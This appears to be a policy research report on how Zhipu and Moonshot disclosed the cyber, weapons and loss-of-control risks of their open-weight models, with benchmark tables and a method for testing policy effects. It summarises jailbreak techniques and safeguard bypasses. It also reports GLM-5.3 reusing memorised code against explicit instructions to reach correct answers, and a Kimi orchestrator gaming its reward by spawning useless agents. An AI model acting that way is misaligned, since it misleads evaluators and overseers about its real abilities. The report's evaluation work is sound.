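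| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete attack-development tasks, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but the models in the comparison all scored between 77 and 85 per cent, so the lead means little. The exploit tests matter more for judging danger, because an attacker needs a working exploit as well as a flaw. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score and completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, although it remained well behind Fable 5 on both. KrASIA reports that Zhipu acknowledged that the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

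Accounts differ on how far Zhipu intended this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA says the skills appeared as Zhipu trained the model on longer and more varied software work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the most convincing explanation, which is that Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. "Emergent" therefore fairly describes the exploit scores but is misleading for CyberGym.

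In the card's footnotes, Zhipu gives a good deal of detail about how it ran the tests. It lists time limits, software versions and the number of tasks, and explains how it stopped the model from cheating. On CyberGym, for example, it removed the code's version history, which might have revealed the answer, and blocked all but a few websites.

Those precautions do not stop a model from remembering code it saw in training. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, examined GLM-5.3's successful runs in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. Irregular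 had seen the same behaviour in closed models. CyberGym also uses known flaws, so the 84.5 per cent may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find new ones.

The exploit scores look more reliable. In July, CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Zhipu's figures are 24.4 and 40.0, which is close given that CAISI used a different version of the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic obtained complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench with GLM-5.3, compared with 56 of 410 with its own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but its result is consistent with Zhipu's.

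Zhipu does not explain in the card what the scores mean for safety. It does not describe an attack that GLM-5.3 might make easier, compare the model with human experts, or name a score that would be too high for open release. It also does not say whether the model's safeguards affected the results. The *STREAM* checklist includes items like these for reports on chemical and biological tests, and they would be just as useful here.

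The footnotes also say that in one coding test, Zhipu used fixed rules and a second AI model to catch "malicious behaviors" by the model, such as unauthorised downloads. So Zhipu, like DeepSeek, expected its agent to look for shortcuts, but it treats them only as a threat to the accuracy of its scores. The card has no results on loss of control or on biological or chemical weapons.

### The two-week delay

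Axios reports that when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu would use that time to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's coding subscription and API, but only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive cyber functions, under a "trusted access" programme.

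Unlike Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max earlier that month, this was a staged release with a stated safety reason. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a governance researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. The announcement came four weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, but Zhipu cited the risk of cyberattack, whereas Xi had warned about loss of control.

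Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work. As with DeepSeek's R1, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Zhipu admitted on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model. DeepSeek had acknowledged a similar risk in its peer-reviewed R1 paper, but in general terms and months after releasing the weights.

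Zhipu had also worked with outside security specialists. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. According to the article, more than 1,000 were medium to high risk, while Axios reports that Zhipu rated more than 1,000 critical or high. Either account suggests that the model is useful on real software. The trials tested other developers' products, so they could not show whether GLM-5.3's own safeguards worked.

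### What Zhipu published with the weights

Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Zhipu said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before the release because the model had advanced cyber capabilities. The article gives no findings from that evaluation.

The model card gave none either in early September, and did not mention the evaluation, the delay or the safeguards. Hugging Face users would learn that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at cyber tasks, but not that Zhipu had considered this a reason to wait. Readers also cannot tell whether the evaluation covered weapons as well as hacking, whether it revealed any problems, or what Zhipu changed as a result. Zhipu may have shared more with its security partners or with regulators.

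The evaluation probably could not have changed the decision to release. Zhipu said at the start that the delay would last about two weeks, and it kept to that schedule. If it had been deciding whether to publish the weights at all, it could have named a result that would stop the release. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to set limits of that kind, and they clearly suited a model whose cyber skills had grown faster than expected.

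Zhipu did change the licence for GLM-5.3. It had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on users. The GLM-5.3 licence requires some companies to pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence, this applies only to companies that sell access to models as a service and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeds 10 billion dollars over twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how it works.

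This condition does little to prevent misuse. An attacker who downloads the weights needs no review, and neither does a small hosting company with careless customers. Very large cloud companies are among the best able to monitor customers, and they also compete with Zhipu to sell access to its models. The condition therefore looks at least as much like commercial protection as a safety measure.

### Outside tests of the released model

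Irregular tested Zhipu's official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

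Irregular recorded no refusals from GLM-5.3, and this is the closest available check on the two weeks of extra work. In July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 turned down openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits in longer tasks. Irregular's result suggests that the released GLM-5.3 had much the same gap. The two organisations used different tasks, so their results cannot show whether refusals became more or less common between the models. But training GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks did not make it reject the tasks Irregular set.

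Some compliance with offensive requests is deliberate, because security professionals run the same kinds of task to test their own systems. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Zhipu could have explained in the model card which offensive tasks the model should refuse, and why.

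Anthropic found that relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Its researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. These results were predictable for an open-weight model, but they limit what any safeguard training could have achieved in two weeks.

In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This is weak evidence about loss of control, since the model broke a rule within a test rather than resisting a human who was trying to stop it. The result still supports Irregular's advice to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

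### GLM-5.3-Flash

On 26 August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash and its weights, two days before the weights of the larger GLM-5.3 came out. It also confirmed that Flash was the anonymous model people had been testing as "Ox Alpha", according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. Its MIT licence lets even the largest cloud companies sell access to it without a security review.

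The difference may have an innocent explanation, since a smaller model is usually less capable and Zhipu could have tested Flash privately while people were using it under another name. But in Anthropic's tests, as Kumari describes them, Flash could also build a working exploit from flaws that were already public. If Zhipu measured Flash's cyber skills and judged them low enough for immediate release, publishing that result would have made its reason for treating the two models differently much clearer.

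The delay was also a weaker precaution because, for its last two days, anyone could download a smaller model with at least some of the same dangerous skills.

### A warning and an advertisement

Zhipu used the cyber scores to market GLM-5.3. They are in the same table as the coding results, and the card calls the model "state of the art" on CyberGym. Co-founder Tang Jie described the model on X as "ready for cyber defense", and KrASIA calls cybersecurity a new selling point for the company. Zhipu has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so investors as well as customers read its launch claims. A delay on safety grounds can also be good publicity, because it implies the model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

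However, a pure advertisement would not have told customers that the model was more capable than Zhipu had expected, or that the company would lose control over how people used the weights. Zhipu also made customers wait at a time of intense competition, two days after Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the launch as a warning, though he too works for a competitor. On 17 August he linked to it in a post arguing that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If Zhipu meant to impress investors, it did not succeed immediately, as its shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement.

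The launch announcements of 14 and 28 August included the warning about risk, while the model card kept the scores that made the model look good. People who download the model later are more likely to read the card than an old announcement, even though the card contains the least about risk.

### Disclosure levels

GLM-5.3 narrowly reaches level 4 for cyberattack. Zhipu published test results for the risk, described the extent of the model's abilities, and cited those abilities as its reason for withholding the weights. The score would be 3 under a stricter reading that required results from the two-week evaluation itself. The card alone would score 0, because it presents the cyber results as achievements and has no other safety content.

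| Flagship release | Date | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | June 2024 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 2 at most | Probably 2 at most | Unscored |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 4 | 1 (provisional) | 1 (provisional) |

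The limits on GLM-5.2's documentation level are based on CAISI's statement that Zhipu reported no cyber or safeguard results. Even if Zhipu mentioned the danger of cyberattack there, its documentation level rose by at least two between June and August. No DeepSeek or Qwen flagship with a known level shows a comparable rise.

GLM-5.3 gets a provisional 1 in the other two risk areas because Zhipu described general safeguards at the launch. These scores would rise if other launch material discusses weapons or loss of control. The lack of a biology result is the more surprising omission, because CAISI had reported only a month earlier that GLM-5.2, which shares its base model with GLM-5.3, answered sensitive biology questions more readily than its American rivals.

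## Kimi's documentation, from k1.5 to K3

Moonshot did not sign the December 2024 pledge or help draft TC260's requirements, so official requests gave it less reason to write about risk than they gave the other three developers. Yet in its report on K2, its July 2025 flagship, Moonshot named chemical and biological weapons as a subject of its safety tests. No DeepSeek or Qwen flagship report with a known disclosure level does that.

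Moonshot published its report on k1.5, its flagship before K2, in January 2025. We have not determined what, if anything, that report says about safety, so it is unclear whether K2's testing was new for Moonshot or continued an earlier practice.

### How Moonshot tested K2

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) compares the model's safety with that of three other open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The team used Promptfoo, a publicly available program that writes hostile prompts and analyses the answers. Human reviewers then went over the results several times, with the same person judging every case in a given test set.

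The prompts covered 47 subjects in five categories.

| Category | Subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, insults, self-harm, sexual content |
| Criminal | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, illegal drugs, copyright violations |
| Misinformation | 11 | Hallucination, political opinions, religious sensitivity, excessive agency |
| Privacy | 5 | Exposure of personal data, directly or through social engineering |
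| Security | 11 | Malicious code, extraction of the model's hidden instructions |

Moonshot reported results for five ways of making each request: asking directly, Base64 encoding, prompt injection, iterative jailbreaking and "Crescendo" attacks. Base64 turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. A prompt injection contains instructions meant to override the model's own. An iterative jailbreak repeatedly rewrites a failed prompt, and a Crescendo attack begins with harmless questions and escalates over the conversation.

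The two categories closest to frontier risk are criminal content and security. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed, so a higher percentage indicates a safer model.

| Category and attack | K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, direct request | 100 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Criminal, Base64 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 98 |
| Criminal, prompt injection | 76 | 92 | 70 | 98 |
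| Criminal, iterative jailbreak | 58 | 21 | 26 | 53 |
| Criminal, Crescendo | 56 | 32 | 42 | 59 |
| Security, direct request | 78 | 76 | 70 | 90 |
| Security, Base64 | 83 | 83 | 63 | 95 |
| Security, prompt injection | 88 | 98 | 66 | 84 |
| Security, iterative jailbreak | 44 | 61 | 44 | 78 |
| Security, Crescendo | 68 | 88 | 68 | 88 |

K2 passed every test that asked directly for criminal content, but failed more than 40 per cent of those that used persistent attacks. Its lowest pass rate on any test was for security under iterative jailbreaks, where it failed more than half the cases. Under the same attack, it passed only 77 per cent of privacy cases, while the other three models each passed at least 93 per cent.

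Moonshot highlighted a more flattering result under iterative jailbreaks, where K2 passed 92 per cent of the cases in the harmful category and the best rival passed 75 per cent. But across all five categories and five attacks, Qwen3 did better than K2 in 14 of the 25 comparisons and tied in three. Moonshot published the full set, which makes the results more credible than a selection of good scores would have been.

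Many of the differences are too small to mean much. Moonshot generated three prompts for each combination of subject and attack, or six where Promptfoo worked in both English and Chinese. The pass rates for criminal content under the four indirect attacks are all consistent with 66 prompts, six for each of the eleven subjects. K2's lead over Qwen3 under iterative jailbreaks is therefore three prompts.

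### What the K2 results say about frontier risk

Moonshot gave one pass rate for the whole criminal category, so readers cannot tell how K2 answered the questions about chemical and biological weapons. Its failures could have been on those questions or on others in the category, such as copyright. Even a separate weapons score would have been based on about six prompts for each indirect attack, far too few to support a conclusion about chemical or biological weapons risk.

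The security category has a similar problem, because it combines requests for malicious code with attempts to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or list its tools. Such a leak matters to a company running a chatbot, but it does not help anyone break into someone else's network.

K2 therefore scores 2 on the disclosure scale for both cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Moonshot said it had tested K2 on both risks but reported no separate result for either. Qwen2 scores 1 because its report named neither risk. K2 scores 1 for loss of control because Moonshot put "excessive agency", which might otherwise seem relevant, under misinformation, along with hallucination and users' overreliance on the model.

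Like other tests of refusals, these did not measure how useful K2's help would be. Moonshot acknowledged that human review made the results partly subjective. It also wrote that some of the tests, which involved the misuse of tools and programming interfaces, suited agents better than a base language model. The second reservation is odd, because Moonshot presented K2 as a model built for agents and devoted much of the report to its use of tools. These tests were arguably the closest to how it expected customers to use the model.

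Moonshot first published the report in July 2025 but revised it on 3 February 2026, and the figures above come from the revision. If the original included the safety tests, they came out about two months before version 2.0 of TC260's framework, and Moonshot published safety results for R1 before DeepSeek published its own, which were peer-reviewed.

### K2 Thinking and K2.5

Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November 2025, two months after TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In promoting the model's independence, Moonshot claimed that it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. It is unclear whether Moonshot also published safety results for K2 Thinking, so the model has no assigned disclosure level.

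The report on the next flagship, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), is dated 2 February 2026. It sorts its benchmarks into six groups: reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, images, video and computer use. It has no group for safety, although the K2 report had a safety section alongside its capability results. Independent researchers who evaluated K2.5 also wrote that the model was released without a safety evaluation.

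One cyber score does appear, under coding. K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GLM-5.3 later scored 84.5 on the same test. Moonshot cited K2.5's result as proof that the model was effective at "security-oriented software analysis" but did not discuss how an attacker might use the same skill.

Moonshot also described the qualities it rewarded in training. For open-ended tasks, it used AI graders aligned with what it calls Kimi's values, such as helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, attractive output and strict obedience to instructions. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention avoiding harmful content, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report included among its rules for a good answer.

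The main novelty in K2.5 was "Agent Swarm", in which one model divides a job into parts and creates other agents to do them. Moonshot found that, because training rewarded the coordinating model for working in parallel, it could learn to raise its score by creating many agents without dividing the job usefully. Moonshot added a second reward for finished subtasks to prevent this. Like DeepSeek in its paper on sandboxes, Moonshot treated the behaviour as a problem of training efficiency and did not discuss what it might mean for human control of the finished system.

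### Whether the record moved backwards

The available evidence suggests that Moonshot's safety documentation declined between K2 and K2.5. K2.5 scores a provisional 0 in all three areas, down from 2, 2 and 1 for K2. A safety passage in an appendix could raise the score, but Moonshot would still have moved the subject from a full section to the back of the report. K2 Thinking, released between the two, is unscored, so the drop may have come with that release.

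A lack of time or resources is a poor explanation. Moonshot had already set up the Promptfoo tests, and it chose the tool because it could generate and analyse prompts on a large scale. Human review would have taken time, but the K2.5 team ran dozens of capability benchmarks and repeated many of them on rival models.

The safety tests were no less relevant to K2.5 than to K2. K2.5 was far more of an agent, so the tool-misuse tests that Moonshot had thought unsuitable in 2025 would have suited it better. The revision of the K2 report that contains the safety section is dated one day after the K2.5 report, so Moonshot was working on the K2 report at the time and can hardly have forgotten the section.

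Between K2 and K2.5, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, CAICT tested open-source coding models, and Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo session. The omission of safety test results from K2.5's documentation is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that official concern was steadily pushing developers to disclose more. However, Moonshot may have tested K2.5 privately, and nothing obliged it to publish the results.

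### The release of K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a day before Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, and made the model available immediately through its apps and API. In the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the weights by 27 July and said it was using the time to settle technical details with the companies and volunteers whose software would run the model. Because Moonshot gave an engineering reason for this staged release, it does not count towards level 4.

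*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights on schedule with a 47-page technical report. The abstract of that report, *Kimi K3* (2026), focuses on the model's architecture, its 2.8 trillion parameters and its training efficiency. It is unclear whether the full report also covers safety, so K3 has not been assigned a disclosure level.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, has no safety section. It advertises long coding sessions "with minimal human oversight", a quality that a safety evaluator would want to examine. It lists nine coding benchmarks, none devoted to cyber skills, and omits CyberGym, which Moonshot had used for K2.5. The card therefore provides less information about K3's ability to find software flaws than the earlier report did about K2.5's.

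One footnote does mention safeguards, but only those on other companies' models. Moonshot's own coding test has 80 tasks, some on cybersecurity and safety, and American models declined some of the work: Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot disclosed these numbers because refusals can lower a rival's score. It gave no refusal figure for K3, which would have shown whether its own model had comparable safeguards.

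The K3 licence does not focus on misuse either. Its commercial terms require a company that sells access to models and earns more than 20 million dollars a year to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot, and they require the largest commercial products to display the model's name. They do not include a security review like the one in the GLM-5.3 licence.

### What the British and American institutes found

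UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on 12 August. They concluded that K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that Zhipu later used for GLM-5.3, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result on the test is running arbitrary code on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

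The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes took this to mean that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

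That single success does not prove that K3 could break into an ordinary company's network. The simulated network had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

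The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. They gave no refusal rate and did not test other kinds of request, so K3 may have refused in cases they did not try. The weights were not yet public when the institutes first published their findings, so they had presumably tested a hosted version. If so, the safeguards fell short even where Moonshot or a partner could still have added filters.

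The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Irregular, which later tested GLM-5.3, reached a less reassuring conclusion about K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches better than GLM-5.2. In the vulnerability research runs, however, K3 did not turn its findings into a confirmed security impact.

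UK AISI also warned against being reassured by the gap between open and closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and it called their growing cyber skills "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot had time to respond to the joint assessment in K3's documentation, because it was still editing the model card when the assessment appeared on 23 July. The card includes benchmark scores that Moonshot collected that day. Moonshot could have cited the finding that K3 trailed the frontier as an argument for releasing the weights, but the card mentions neither that finding nor the one about safeguards.

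### The cyber restrictions in K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot changed its approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announcing in late October 2026 that it had deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports.

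Moonshot made the change in training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found that hacking material and vulnerability research tasks had ended up in mid-training, in which a developer refines a model on selected data, and in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed them from both stages and kept general coding.

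Leaving material out of training suits an open-weight model better than a filter does, because every copy of the model has the same gap. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model what Moonshot left out, but that takes more work than switching off a safeguard.

Moonshot also published results from an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* identifies as "xdev-bench-hard". K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the problems, and a similar version without the restrictions solved 90.5 per cent. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the restrictions, which makes this a better experiment than most safety results from Chinese developers.

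The effect was modest. The share of problems the model failed to solve doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still solved 81.0 per cent, more than its predecessor. So Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' offensive ability but did not reverse it, and "curbed" is accurate only in comparison with the model it could have released. No outsider had verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. Because the test is internal, the score cannot be compared with K3's 32 per cent on ExploitBench.

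Moonshot's stated aim is also less strict than it sounds. The "absolute frontier" includes closed models, and Moonshot maintained that K3.1 Pro was below the best of these in cyber capability. Open models could become much more dangerous every year and still meet this aim if closed models improved as fast. The aim also does not account for access. American companies restrict who may use their strongest cyber functions, but anyone can download Kimi's weights.

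China had proposed export controls the week before the announcement. The draft, which was still open for public comment, would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. It is unlikely to have prompted Moonshot's restrictions, since the company must have removed the data before it finished training the model. Moonshot may have known about the draft in advance, or it may have been reacting to the July assessment or to Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August.

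Whatever the reason, Moonshot altered its service and publicly documented the change. It explained the method, gave a result and stated a limit on what it would release. It released the weights in early November, as promised.

### Disclosure levels

| Flagship release | Date | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1.5 | January 2025 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
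| K2 | July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| K2.5 | February 2026 | 0 (provisional) | 0 (provisional) | 0 (provisional) |
| K3 | July 2026 | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | At least 3 | Unscored | Unscored |

K3.1 Pro reaches level 3 because Moonshot offered the model's cyber result as evidence that the company had reduced the risk. It arguably reaches level 4, since Moonshot set a condition for releasing the weights and argued that the model met it. But Moonshot promised a release date in the same announcement as the result, and is not known to have named a score that would have kept the weights private. The restrictions concerned only cyberattack, not the chemical and biological weapons that Moonshot had included in its K2 tests fifteen months earlier.

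## Releases before and after each signal

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot released 22 flagships between May 2024 and October 2026. Chinese officials, experts and industry bodies sent 16 signals between July 2024 and September 2026. The table below lists both chronologically, with the signals in italics. A dash means the level is undetermined, "≤2" means 2 at most, and "≥3" means 3 or more. Most levels are provisional.

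Two outside reviews narrow some of the gaps in the developer records. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for tests of dangerous capabilities in the documents for Qwen3-Max and found none. For GLM-5, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists one cyber score, which the institute considers unrelated to risk assessment, and no details of any other dangerous-capability test. Neither model can therefore score above 2. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the Qwen3 report has one to three sentences on removing unsafe training data, so that model scores at least 1.

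| Date | Release or signal | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June 2024 | GLM-4 | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | Qwen2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | *Third Plenum decision* | | | |
| September 2024 | *TC260 framework 1.0* | | | |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
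| December 2024 | *Company pledge* | | | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | – | – | – |
| January–April 2025 | *Ding at Davos; CnAISDA's launch paper; Politburo session on AI* | | | |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 | ≥1 | ≥1 | ≥1 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| July 2025 | *Li at the World AI Conference* | | | |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | *TC260 framework 2.0* | | | |
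| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By November 2025 | Qwen3-Max | ≤2 | ≤2 | ≤2 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | *CAICT report and coding tests; arms control white paper* | | | |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2026 | *Xi at a Politburo session* | | | |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | ≤2 | ≤2 | ≤2 |
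| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | – | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2026 | *Policy on AI agents* | | | |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ≤2 | ≤2 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | *Xi at the World AI Conference* | | | |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| September 2026 | *Wang's press conference; Chen's article; TC260 framework 3.0* | | | |
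| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | ≥3 | – | – |

DeepSeek V3 stands above the pledge because the pledge came too late to affect it.

### What moved, and after which signal

Cyberattack is the only area with a confirmed increase. Zhipu's level rose by at least two between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's by at least three between Kimi K2.5 and K3.1 Pro. Both new models appeared after Xi's speech of July 2026, and no other signal came between Zhipu's two releases. But Xi warned about loss of control, and neither company is known to have written more about that. CAICT gave a warning much more relevant to cyberattack in November 2025, when it obtained attack code from open-source models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The next three flagships with an exact level, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4, all scored 0 for cyberattack.

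The date of Moonshot's increase is also uncertain. K3 came out the day before Xi's speech and has no level yet. If K3's technical report presents cyber results as evidence about safety, the increase began before the speech.

Moonshot's K2, released in July 2025, has the highest exact level on biological and chemical weapons, at 2. Moonshot's level fell to 0 with K2.5, although the central government had described the combination of AI and chemicals as a growing risk between the two releases. GLM-5.3 is at level 1.

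A response to version 2.0 of TC260's framework should have been easiest to see in the levels for loss of control. TC260 also told developers in that version to test regularly for this risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek and Moonshot both went from level 1 to level 0 with later flagships, and no flagship has an exact level above 1.

Moonshot did not sign the December 2024 pledge, but its K2 documentation scored higher on cyberattack and weapons than any 2025 document from DeepSeek, which did sign. This is weak evidence that the pledge didn't work, since an effective pledge should have helped its three signatories gain on Moonshot that year. The evidence is weak because k1.5 has no level, so we can't tell whether Moonshot had changed or had always written more, and because the 2025 levels for Alibaba and Zhipu are too vague to compare.

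### How to test a signal as a natural experiment

A natural experiment compares outcomes before and after an event outside the researcher's control, or with and without it. Each of Beijing's signals could in principle serve as such an event, because researchers did not control when it came.

The simplest comparison subtracts the average score before the signal from the average score after it. DeepSeek's flagship models from before version 2.0 of the framework score 1 in every area and those from after it score 0, so the change is minus one. That change alone does not show the framework's effect, because DeepSeek might have cut its safety passages anyway.

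If a developer had already been adding a little to its documentation with each release for two years, another small addition after a speech would not be evidence of a change in practice. Checking for such a trend requires at least two earlier releases with known levels of documentation. Zhipu's exact level is unknown for releases before GLM-5.3, so its jump could be a sudden change or the last step of a gradual one.

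A developer that had seen a draft of TC260's framework could have changed its documentation months before the framework was published. Its "before" documents would then already include part of the response, and the comparison would understate the change. Leaving out releases from the months just before a signal reduces this problem, but there are so few releases that this also removes much of the evidence.

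How quickly a developer can respond to a signal depends on what the response involves. A developer can add a warning to a launch post in an afternoon. New tests take longer, and a change to the training data has to happen before training ends. In the four weeks after Xi's speech, Zhipu could have decided to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but it would have had little time to retrain the model. Peer review can add months, as it did for the R1 paper.

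A researcher should fix the expected lag between a signal and a response before looking at the results. The 16 signals came less than two months apart on average, so almost any release followed one closely and could easily be mistaken for a response to it.

The last requirement is a comparison group, made up of developers who were not the audience for Beijing's signals but worked in the same industry during the same months. Their change gives an estimate of what would have happened in China without the signal. The calculation is called a difference in differences:

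Estimated effect = (Chinese level after − Chinese level before) − (comparison level after − comparison level before)

In an invented example, the Chinese developers average 1.0 on cyberattack before a signal and 2.0 after it, while foreign developers go from 1.5 to 2.25. The estimated effect is the Chinese change of 1.0 minus the foreign change of 0.75, or 0.25. Three quarters of the Chinese increase would probably have happened without the signal. The foreign developers' higher starting point does not affect the estimate, since the formula uses only changes.

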